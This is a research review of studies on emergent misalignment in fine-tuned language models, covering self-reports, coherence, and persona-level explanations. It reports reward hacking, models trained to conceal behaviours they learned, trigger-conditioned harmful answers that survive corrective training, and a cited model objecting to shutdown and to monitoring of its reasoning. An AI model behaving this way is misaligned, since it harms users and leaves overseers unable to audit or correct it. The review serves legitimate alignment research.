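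Deep implantation can have side effects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compared the usual method, which needs a new training run for each fact, with a single model trained to accept whatever fact appears in a special field of its prompt. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, that model acted on the false fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. It abandoned the false fact more easily than the separately trained models when users pushed back. But the separately trained models had become worse at telling real things from fictional ones, while doing as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

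Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not use document training, so it is unknown whether the deeper belief it produces would reduce misalignment further.

### From facts to values

Training a flattering model to be frank changes a disposition, so a probe has no true statement to compare with a false one. By analogy, the model might become misaligned if it learned to give frank replies while still preferring to please. Existing studies test only parts of this idea.

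In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to implant the belief that reward hacking is acceptable. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of solving it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to expose such flaws. The model then spoke well of the practice, defended it in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably. Next, the researchers gave it programming problems with faulty tests, so that it could earn a reward only by cheating.

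The model trained on the documents became more misaligned than one trained without them. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. If the new belief had removed the conflict between cheating and being a good assistant, the model should have become less misaligned. In ordinary models, calling the hacks acceptable in the prompt during training did prevent the misalignment.

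However, another set of documents, which linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, did have an effect. The original model did not associate the two, but models trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers after they later learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They tested only one model, but the result shows that a belief can pass the usual tests of depth without controlling what the model learns from later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed on whether such effects survive later training.

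In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, and in some cases then trained it on answers typical of the other party. When they scaled back the weight changes from the last stage, 48% to 59% of the reversed answers flipped, compared with at most 1% when both stages had favoured the same party. The test itself accounts for part of this difference, since scaling back the last stage undoes the reversal.

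Further training is a fairer test. Examples favouring the other party flipped 35% to 37% of answers in the reversed models and 20% to 26% in the consistent ones, and the gap was wider after three stages of training. Prompts urging the model to switch sides changed few answers in either group. The old preference apparently had a lasting effect that ordinary conversation would not reveal. Supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set of opinions brought the model close to neutral, but DPO on the same set left it near its old preference. Liu and colleagues had installed the original preferences themselves, in models with no Assistant persona, and they did not test for broad misalignment.

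Conflict can also damage a value that a developer wants to keep. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training on helpfulness reduced an implanted compassion for animals below the level of a model that had never received it, while training on code did not. The study did not measure whether the rest of the character changed.

The closest result on misalignment itself is in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025). Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular preferences in art, music and architecture, after which 15.9% of its answers to Betley's questions were misaligned. Training on popular preferences had a notably smaller effect. The model may have been stating preferences it did not hold, but Woodruff did not measure what it preferred before or after training. Misaligned models also tend to express unpopular tastes, so the network may already associate such tastes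 with bad characters.

A third possibility is that unfamiliar data causes some misalignment regardless of its content. *Position* (2026) found misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, and attributed it to a harmless shift in the kind of text. This could also explain part of the effect of false facts, because the true answers used as controls were more familiar to the model as well as more believable.

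A direct test would be to train a model against a preference it is known to have, measure how much of that preference survives, and then look for misalignment. The probe that Gilg and colleagues used to predict a model's choices between tasks could measure the surviving preference. *The Value Axis* (2026) gives some reason to think training can change preferences internally as well as in the output. After DPO had taught models to pick an arbitrary word, the internal value they assigned to that word rose, even in ordinary sentences. But the models had no strong preference against the word to begin with, whereas a model trained to stop flattering would already have a habit of doing it.

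## When an edited model's self-description does not match its conduct

A developer could ask an edited model to describe itself. This would take much less effort than testing its behaviour, but it only works if the model's self-description changes along with its conduct. Emergent misalignment is a good test case because the conduct changes so much. Under the persona selection model, a character who gives reckless advice on every subject might well call itself reckless too, although a malicious character could lie.

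### Asking a model about itself

Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on each of six harmful datasets: insecure code, and bad advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security. To measure conduct, they asked each model 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous activities. A judge model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), and they counted anything above 3 as harmful. They scored each model on a single answer per question and on the worst of ten answers.

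They then asked the models about themselves in several ways. In the self-assessment test, a model places itself between "aligned" and "misaligned" by choosing a label, giving a number, rating how well a statement fits it, or answering in a particular language. In the language version, the prompt might state that harmless agents always reply in French and harmful ones in German. The score is the average of the four formats, from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned).

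In another test, two-AI identification, the model reads descriptions of two AI systems and chooses the one it more closely resembles. One might describe a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes, and the other an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary. The test used 150 such pairs, and each model's choice for a pair was its majority answer over ten runs.

For output recognition, the researchers showed a model one of its own answers beside a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to write. The original Qwen wrote the substitutes, matching the length and style of the real answer but reversing its harmfulness. Finally, the models had to predict the score the judge would give their answers.

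### Coherent and inverted personas

The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice picked the description of the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. Their conduct matched this choice, because the worst of ten answers was harmful for 87% to 93% of questions. Weckauff and colleagues call these coherent-persona models.

The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice picked the aligned system every time, but their worst answers were harmful for 65%, 97% and 92% of questions, respectively. These are inverted-persona models, which behave harmfully while identifying as aligned.

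The models split the same way when asked to recognise their own outputs. The insecure-code model identified 97% of its low-harm answers as its own but only 14% of its high-harm ones. The financial model identified 99% of its high-harm answers but did no better than chance on its low-harm ones. Every pair contained one harmful and one harmless answer, so a model could produce these results without recognising its own writing, simply by picking the answer that fit its self-description.

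The split also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description in 95%, 81% and 76% of trials, while those trained on code, security and law chose the aligned one in 99%, 90% and 86%.

The term "inverted" overstates the mismatch. On the self-assessment scale, the three inverted Qwen models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Their self-descriptions had moved towards misalignment but not past the midpoint. A forced choice hides a shift of this size, especially after a majority vote, because a model that leans only slightly towards "aligned" can still choose it every time.

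The worst-of-ten figures may also make harmful conduct look more typical than it is. If every answer had the same chance of being harmful, a rate of about 10% per answer would produce the insecure-code model's 65%. A self-description that placed such a model closer to the aligned system would be accurate. But this can't explain the whole split, because the security and legal models were among the most harmful of the six.

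### Possible causes of the split

The split matches the source of the data, since all three datasets that produced coherent personas came from one earlier project and the other three came from two others. Some habit in how each project wrote its examples could therefore matter more than the subject. The difference between code and ordinary prose does not account for the split, because the security and legal datasets contain advice too. Weckauff and colleagues leave open which property of the data is responsible.

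They also looked for the cause in the models' activations. They computed one direction that separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and another for "misaligned" versus "aligned" self-assessments. Within each model the two directions were nearly at right angles, so conduct and self-description could in principle change separately. But this was just as true of the coherent-persona models, so it doesn't explain why conduct and self-description failed to match in only half of the cases. The first direction also came from open-ended answers and the second from short self-ratings, and the difference between these tasks may partly explain why the directions overlap so little.

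### Earlier evidence that self-reports track conduct

An earlier study that Weckauff also worked on, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), reached a more optimistic conclusion. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then realigned the models by training them on correct versions of the same data. At each stage they measured how harmful the model's answers were (using the worst of ten), how often it chose the harmful option in hypothetical dilemmas, and how it assessed itself. The table gives averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

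| Stage | Harmfulness | Harmful choices | Self-assessed misalignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Trivia, realigned | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Code, realigned | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Across all fifteen models, harmfulness and self-assessment had a rank correlation of 0.79. This shows that self-reports can distinguish an untouched model from a badly misaligned one, but it is weaker evidence about the cases in between. The medium-sized model trained on insecure code was more harmful than the largest one (0.56 against 0.41), yet it rated itself much less misaligned (0.28 against 0.51). After realignment, the smallest trivia model still scored 0.60 for harmfulness but only 0.14 for self-assessed misalignment, so a developer who relied on its self-report would have thought the repair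 had worked.

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. On the aligned–misaligned scale alone, the GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.40, within the range of Qwen's inverted personas. Vaugrante and colleagues emphasised that this was far above the original model's score. Weckauff and colleagues also used forced-choice tests, in which a partial shift looks like no shift.

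### Knowing a habit without knowing a character

Models can be much better at reporting a narrow habit. Behavioural self-awareness is the ability to describe a learned behaviour that the training examples demonstrated but never named. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the coding version of Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code and asked it questions such as whether the code it writes is secure. The model acknowledged the insecurity in 82% of its answers, and in 85% when the researchers trained only a rank-one adapter on a single layer.

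This ability did not carry over between topics. The team also trained models to make risky economic choices, and the directions behind the two kinds of self-report had almost nothing in common. Steering with the vector from one topic produced accurate self-reports about the other in only 10% to 22% of answers. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting "self-aware personas" for particular contexts instead of forming a unified picture of themselves.

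A model could then report that its code is insecure and still identify as an aligned assistant, because it answers the two questions from different things it has learned. This also counts against the idea that inverted personas are simply lying, since a model hiding its character would have reason to hide the insecure code too. But the evidence is indirect, because the studies used different versions of Qwen and neither tested one model on both kinds of question.

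Even a model with a coherent persona can lack other kinds of self-knowledge, such as the ability to recognize its own writing. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed models two summaries of the same news article, one their own and one by Claude, and asked which they had written. After training on bad medical or financial advice, Qwen 2.5 32B identified its own summary at about chance level. In the test by Weckauff and colleagues, models trained on such advice readily claimed their harmful answers as their own, but they could identify those answers by their harmfulness, a cue that was missing when both summaries were harmless.

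### Changing the self-description separately

Further training can change how a model describes itself without changing its conduct. Weckauff and colleagues used a dataset of 600 examples in which an AI claims to be conscious and to have feelings. *Consciousness Cluster*, the post that introduced this dataset, reports that GPT-4.1 trained on it objects to being shut down or having its reasoning monitored, but remains mostly aligned and cooperative.

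For the three coherent-persona datasets, the effect depended on the order of training. Models trained on the consciousness data before the harmful advice rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the advice alone, but gave harmful answers at almost the same rate. When the consciousness data came second, both harmful answers and self-assessed misalignment fell.

After the training on harmful advice, training the models to deny being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so claiming to be conscious can't be the whole reason for the improvement. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because a third dataset, about self-awareness, did not have the same effect. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that both the claims and the denials reinforce the model's identity as an AI system, which may strengthen the standard Assistant persona.

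### Introspection or the same character speaking

When a coherent-persona model calls itself misaligned, it may be reporting something about its own workings, or it may just be continuing in character, as an actor playing a villain can call the villain wicked without examining himself. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) reserve the word introspection for reports that are both faithful (they match behaviour) and grounded (the process behind the behaviour also causes the report). A report can be true but ungrounded, as when a model calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting its architecture (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026).

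Weckauff and colleagues point out that staying in character would be enough to explain the coherent personas they observed. Their score-prediction test somewhat supports this explanation. All six models overestimated the harmfulness of their harmless answers and underestimated that of their harmful ones, and seeing the answer first helped only a little. If the coherent-persona models knew their own conduct in detail, one would expect them to predict better than the inverted ones, but they did not. However, guesses near the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern, so the test is weak evidence either way.

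Atkinson and colleagues separated the two possibilities in a simpler setting. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of a hundred fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences:

U(x) = Σ pᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is a feature of the product, such as a washing machine's noise, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and pᵢ is how much the character cares about it. The training data contained only choices. The researchers estimated the weights pᵢ from the model's choices, asked the model to state them in a separate conversation, and correlated the two sets.

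The model learned to make the intended choices before it could accurately report how it was choosing. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. An edit that stops early could therefore change a model's conduct without changing its self-description to match. This may contribute to inverted personas, but it can't be the full explanation, since Weckauff and colleagues used the same training settings for all six datasets.

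To test for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. The average cosine similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in faithful models and 0.08 in unfaithful ones. The same comparison on a coherent-persona model could show whether its harmful advice and its confession have a common cause. So far, the method has worked only on these artificial preferences, which belong to invented characters rather than the Assistant.

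There is good evidence that ordinary models' broad self-descriptions are mostly not introspective. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had twelve models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, bias and lying under pressure. Even when the models had seen the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24 on average. The correlation was 0.28 when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, and 0.35 when other models' predictions about themselves were averaged. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering.

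This suggests an explanation for the inverted personas. A model may describe itself by drawing on a general picture of AI assistants. If so, an edit that changes its conduct but not that picture will leave it describing itself as a normal, aligned assistant. The coherent personas would then be the cases in which training changed the picture too.

Some of the evidence is positive. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict properties of their own responses did so better than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions changed when their behaviour did. Blandfort and Pawar think results differ across studies because of what the model has to predict. A model can carry out the computations behind a single response when asked, but those computations don't represent its rate of flattery over thousands of conversations.

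### Auditing an edited model

A model's claim to be aligned is poor evidence that an edit went well. In the experiment by Weckauff and colleagues, three of the four Qwen models that identified as aligned were harmful. Developers who want to reduce flattery face a similar problem. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give up a correct answer under pressure, it predicted 0% for every subject, regardless of how often it actually did so. They recommend asking about AI agents in general, which reduces the model's bias in its own favor, but that question can easily miss traits specific to one edited model.

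A confession is more informative, but the consciousness experiment showed that its strength isn't a reliable measure of harm. The most useful self-report may be a graded one that the developer collects before and after the edit. The rise from 0.04 to at least 0.28 would have flagged all three inverted models, while two-AI identification missed them. However, Weckauff and colleagues had no benign control for this test, so fine-tuning itself could have caused some of the rise.

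Developers can also train a model to disclose more about its behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained a single LoRA adapter to make each copy describe its own. They tested the adapter on 56 models that had learned a concerning behaviour and had learned not to admit it. An automated auditor using the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of its attempts, with ten guesses per attempt, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

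The adapter was better at finding separate habits than at explaining them. One model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, the model's self-reports described 16 of these, up from two, but never mentioned trying to get a high score. About 16% of the adapter's reports on models that were not deliberately underperforming wrongly stated that they were.

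Conditional personas are a particular problem for such audits. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that fine-tuning leaves simple traces in a model's activations that make self-reports possible, but that the effect weakens when a behaviour depends on a trigger. Tagade and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code. The model answered "Who are you?" almost normally, but its account of itself broke down when they told it to reply as a Python string.

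## When an edited model contradicts itself from one answer to the next

An edited model may describe itself differently when asked again. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 twenty times, in separate conversations, who it was, and it took the same position every time. A copy fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself.

### Asking the same question twenty times

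The researchers chose 175 short, clear questions where either a lot is at stake or one answer is plainly better, so that ambiguity and indifference are unlikely to explain conflicting answers. In one, the user has drunk four beers and wants to hear that it is fine to drive home. Others ask about the model's goals, its tools, and what it would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. A model that declines to answer every time, or says every time that it doesn't mind, counts as holding a single position.

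Each model answered every question twenty times. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the twenty answers together and sorted them into groups, with mutually compatible answers in the same group. The researchers then computed the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and e^H is the effective number of positions, which is 1 if all the answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. The imaginary model that warned a user against a ruinous business plan in eleven conversations and urged him to invest in the other nine would have an entropy of 0.69, or 1.99 effective positions. A single dissenting answer in twenty would give an entropy of 0.20, or 1.22 effective positions.

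Sixteen unedited models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of 0.06, and each held a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The edited models were all copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, answers that exploit a stated metric instead of doing the task, facts from Hitler's life, scatological answers, or economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant. These edits raised the average entropy by 0.10 to 0.85. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question.

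The judge seems reliable. When the researchers shuffled the answers and ran it again, its verdict on whether a set contained one position or several matched the first 92% of the time, and it sorted all 87 artificial sets correctly. The choice of questions is weaker because, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge, the cases where they expect a clear answer are largely the ones that post-training covers, which may favour the unedited models.

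*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias (being wrong in the same way each time) and variance, and defines incoherence as the share due to variance. Graham and colleagues ran its scoring code on invented answers. Giving the right answer eight times out of nine scored 1.0, the maximum incoherence, while giving the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. On that measure, an edit that corrected a model's systematic mistakes could make it look less coherent.

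### A name without a character

When Graham and colleagues asked the model trained on facts about Hitler "Who are you?", it often gave an answer such as the chancellor of Germany, but it was equally likely to answer Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" Each fact in its training data is innocuous, but together they match Hitler's biography. The model had seemed to be a clear case of a new persona, since earlier researchers reported that it identified as Hitler and expressed extreme views.

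Someone who believes he is Hitler also believes that the person talking to him is somebody else, so he would answer "Who am I?" with a guess or a question. The model gave the same answer whether the question was about itself or the user. This suggests that training had linked the name to the topic of identity instead of giving the Assistant a new identity. The earlier tests could not have revealed the difference, because their five identity questions all asked about the model's own name, parents, birthplace and doctor.

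The same confusion appeared in a version trained mostly on ordinary answers, and on Hitler's answers only after a trigger phrase. When the trigger was present, that model also called the user Hitler.

This is one odd question, and a model might treat it as a guessing game. A link between a name and a topic also wouldn't explain the extreme views by itself. But Graham and colleagues found that the model brought up Hitler and Nazi ideas in many kinds of contexts, as one would expect if training had made the whole subject more prominent.

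Other narrowly trained models also mention their training material in answers unrelated to the prompt. *your model organisms might be fried*, a research note from a team at Arcadia Alignment, examined copies of Qwen-14B trained on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 and a fictional company called Nexus. The models mentioned one of these names in 15% of 18,584 answers. In a sample of 300 of those answers, 41% had no connection with the prompt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found clear traces of the training objective inside narrowly trained models.

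The insecure-code model contradicted itself in other ways. When asked how it differed from a standard assistant, it answered once that it could generate malware, which was close to the truth, and another time that it specialised in romance writing. When asked about unintended goals, one answer was that it wanted power and another was that it broke rules to make the world better. Graham and colleagues suspect that answers like the one about making the world better are a compromise between the new malicious tendencies and the old harmless ones, but they did not look inside the model to check.

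Contradictions like these complicate Weckauff and colleagues' finding that some harmful models identify as aligned. If a model's self-description changes from run to run, researchers have no single self-description to compare with its behavior.

### Damage from narrow training

Fine-tuning may simply have made these models less capable. The two least coherent models, the insecure-code model and the metric-exploiting one, scored 78% and 74% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1. But the Hitler model scored 95%, so a model can lose coherence without getting worse at these problems.

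A variant of the insecure-code model provides a better test of whether lost ability explains the incoherence. The researchers rewrote its training answers to include more reasoning, which brought its mathematics score back to 93%. Its entropy fell by only 0.27, to about 0.62, which is still ten times the average for unedited models. Most of the incoherence therefore remained after the model's measured ability had recovered.

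The economics models contradicted themselves more than GPT-4.1, even though their training data was not overtly harmful. Mixing in an equal amount of harmless data restored their coherence to the original level. This suggests that the data's narrowness is part of the problem, but the team made only a few such runs. If the mixture also weakened the models' political slant, they may be consistent partly because less of the edit remains.

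Graham and colleagues also checked whether the contradictions came from changes in the prompt. They asked twenty questions in three framings each, for instance whether driving barefoot is illegal, asked neutrally, with the offer of a tip, or with a threat. Total entropy splits into two parts:

H(G) = I(G; V) + H(G | V)

G is an answer's group and V is the framing. I(G; V) measures how much the answers vary with the framing, and H(G | V) measures how much they vary when the framing stays the same. Wherever answers varied appreciably, H(G | V) was several times larger than I(G; V). So most of the contradictions in this test came from chance rather than from the model adopting different characters for polite and rude users. A stronger cue than a tip or a threat might produce a bigger difference.

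Arcadia Alignment reports similar results in its note. Most of the fine-tuned models it tested had less consistent preferences than the originals and followed instructions less well, although most kept their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some readers disputed the conclusion that such models are broken. One of the models' developers said the team had deliberately trained some of them without reasoning, which probably explains their malformed reasoning. Another commenter found the evidence on preferences suggestive and the rest weak.

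### A hundred characters answer a questionnaire

An edited model could contradict itself because its own character is unsettled, or because it has become worse at holding any character. To test the second possibility, Costa and Vicente gave models 100 short descriptions of characters to play, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role, a model rated 30 items about morality, such as whether all children need to learn respect for authority. It rated each item ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

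The comparison covered the original, secure-code and insecure-code versions of the four models already scored for alignment, with 30,000 ratings per version. The temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is, was only 0.1, so a stable model should nearly always repeat its rating.

The two main measures come from Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. Susceptibility, S, is how much the characters differ from one another. For each item, the researchers average each character's ten ratings, take the standard deviation of these averages across the 100 characters, and then average the result over the items. Robustness, R, is how well a character repeats itself:

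R = 1 / σ̄

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the ten ratings that one character gives to one item, averaged over all characters and items.

In an invented example, the tour guide answers only two items, ten times each. He gives the first a 4 every time, for a standard deviation of 0, and the second a 3 nine times and a 4 once, for a standard deviation of 0.32. The average standard deviation is 0.16 and R is 6.3. If one of his ten answers to each item differs from the rest by one point, the average is 0.32 and R falls to 3.2. If it differs by two points, the average is 0.63 and R is 1.6, which is 75% below where it started.

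R does not show what kind of inconsistency occurred. The tour guide would also score 3.2 if he answered one item identically ten times and gave one answer that was two points off on the other.

R varies widely among unedited models. In the 2025 study, it was 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5 for GPT-4.1, 9.8 for GPT-4o and 3.3 for DeepSeek V3. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04. A low R after an edit is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's R. For example, a 75% loss would leave GPT-4.1 at 3.6, close to the score of the unedited DeepSeek V3.

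### What benign training does on its own

Robustness fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, the benign control. Most of the loss therefore comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from the harmful content.

How much of the effect comes from harmful training depends on the scale. Because R is the reciprocal of the answers' average spread, a 60% fall in R means the spread is 2.5 times as large, and a 75% fall means it is four times as large. Measured by spread, secure code causes about half of the increase. Benign training has a large effect on either scale.

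Training settings may matter as well. In further experiments on Qwen3.5 and a smaller Qwen model, Costa and Vicente used a lower learning rate and larger batches. Robustness fell by 26% after training on good medical advice, and by 38% to 47% after training on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport. These runs used different data, so they don't isolate the effect of the settings, but they suggest a gentler edit does less damage.

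Harmful training also makes the inconsistencies larger. Among the cases where a character did not give the same rating all ten times, 67% to 71% varied by just one point after training on secure code, while 49% to 74% varied by two points or more after training on insecure code. Gaps of at least four points between the highest and lowest ratings were still rare, but GPT-4o produced them in 109 of 3,000 cases after training on insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning. A tour guide's views are still recognisable if its ratings waver between slight and moderate agreement, but not if they move from strong disagreement to moderate agreement.

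After training on insecure code, all four models also gave more ratings at the ends of the scale, 0 or 5. In GPT-4o, the share of these ratings rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Susceptibility rose by 70% on average across the four models, meaning that the characters' answers differed more. This is not necessarily an improvement, because if two characters who used to answer 2 and 3 now answer 0 and 5, the model has exaggerated the difference between them and lost the intermediate ratings.

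Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment with GPT-4o on a Big Five personality questionnaire, where the ends of the scale are 1 and 5.

| Big Five questionnaire, GPT-4o | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ratings at the ends of the scale | 30% | 27% | 60% |
| Change in susceptibility | – | +1% | +88% |
| Change in robustness | – | −57% | −77% |

Here, training on either secure or insecure code made the answers much less repeatable, but only insecure code made them more extreme. Extreme answers therefore seem to be a better sign of harmful training data than poor repeatability is, although secure code also produced some extreme answers on the moral questionnaire.

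A general loss of ability doesn't explain these results. None of the four models became detectably worse at MMLU after training on insecure code, and all three versions of GPT-4o answered perfectly when they had to look up a number in a table and return it in the same format. The usual text coherence score wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since GPT-4o still scored 96 out of 100 on it after training on insecure code.

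### Counting the directions between characters

Costa and Vicente then looked for a matching change inside Qwen3. They gave it 1,000 character descriptions and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, in all 94 layers. This gives 1,000 points at each layer, one for each character. If the model represents the characters richly, the points should differ from one another in many directions.

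The participation ratio estimates how many directions matter:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance of the points along one of the cloud's principal directions. If two directions each have a variance of 5, PR is 100/50 = 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, PR is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one direction.

PR stays the same if fine-tuning shifts every character in the same direction by the same amount, for example towards villainy. In the final layer, training on insecure code lowered PR by 10.5% from the original model, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. But averaged over all layers, the two kinds of training differed by only half a percentage point.

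This is modest evidence that the characters have become harder to tell apart, and it comes from only one model and one training run of each kind. PR could also fall if the villain affected some characters more than others, because the measure rules out only a uniform shift.

### One darker character, or weaker characters

The simplest account is that fine-tuning replaces the Assistant with a single darker character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) defends a view of this kind. In its experiments, training on data written in character changed behaviour coherently and persistently, and left general abilities intact. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* objects that the evidence consists of correlations with persona vectors and includes no intervention to show that the vectors cause the behaviour.

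Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, intervened by taking a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model and adding it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They also separated two changes that fine-tuning makes inside a model. It drifts back towards its state before post-training, which was a large change but not specific to misalignment, and it moves along the misalignment direction, which was specific to misalignment. This resembles the questionnaire results, where any fine-tuning made the answers less repeatable and harmful data had a further effect.

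A single consistent new character can't explain why a model takes several positions on one question. A mixture of characters could, and the persona selection model allows for one. For example, the old Assistant might write some replies and a villain the rest. If each of the two always takes the same position on a question, the entropy of the answers can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89, so it must have taken more than two positions on some questions. The variant with more reasoning averaged 0.62, which two characters could produce, but only if they split the answers about 70 to 30 on a typical question. A mixture of more characters could produce any of these scores, so the mixture account is hard to refute with entropy alone.

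Role-play tests the mixture idea more directly because the prompt specifies which character to play. If fine-tuning had changed only the odds of each character appearing as the Assistant, a model told to play a tour guide should do so as consistently as before. But the tour guide and the other characters became less consistent, which is the best evidence that fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to stay in character. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a strong enough villain persona might also affect how the model plays other roles.

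Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, argue that training a model to agree with itself should strengthen a bad behaviour that is stable and weaken one that is brittle. They applied several such methods to deliberately misaligned open models. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs with methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers, and in 95% of runs with methods that train it to respond alike to a plain prompt and a leading one. Sycophancy usually increased, though on average it barely rose in models that already had instruction training.

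This fits the idea that emergent misalignment is not a settled character. However, training the models on their own most likely answers, without selecting for agreement, also reduced emergent misalignment in 80% of runs, by less than one percentage point on average. Africa and Mani think most of the effect probably comes from the change in training data rather than the pressure to agree.

Costa and Vicente allow that persona-model collapse, their name for the damage to every character, may occur while the Assistant also shifts towards darker characters. This combined explanation fits the evidence better than either process alone, but it is also harder to disprove, because two causes together can fit almost any pattern of answers.

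They propose testing whether the two processes are separable by training a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in each role. The processes would be separable if the Assistant still became malicious while new characters stayed stable on new questions. The reverse test could use a model from Drake and Eberstadt, who updated all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Only 0.3% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4% for a LoRA adapter trained on the same data. If that model played a hundred characters as crudely as the misaligned models do, a malicious persona could not be causing the damage.

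## How corrective training can leave two characters in one model

Offering a tip or making a threat explained little of the self-contradiction that Graham and colleagues found in edited models. Prompts that resemble the training data can have a much larger effect, even after a developer seems to have repaired the model. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data into the harmful data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which changes the prompts in the training examples. After each remedy, models looked aligned or nearly aligned on standard questions. But they often gave harmful answers again when the prompt contained a cue from the training data, even if the question was about something else. The team calls this conditional misalignment and suggests that the models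 have learned conditional personas.

### Adding harmless data

In one experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They used mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked the eight open questions from Betley's original study, 100 times each, in ordinary wording and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

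With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave no harmful answers to the ordinary versions of these questions. The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1, which gave some harmful answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

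The team also mixed Betley's insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. That rose to 25% when a system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a code template, although the questions had nothing to do with code. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 43% of the time with the template and less than 2.1% of the time without it. Cutting the insecure code to a fifth of the examples made little difference to GPT-4o, which still gave misaligned answers 22% of the time with the template.

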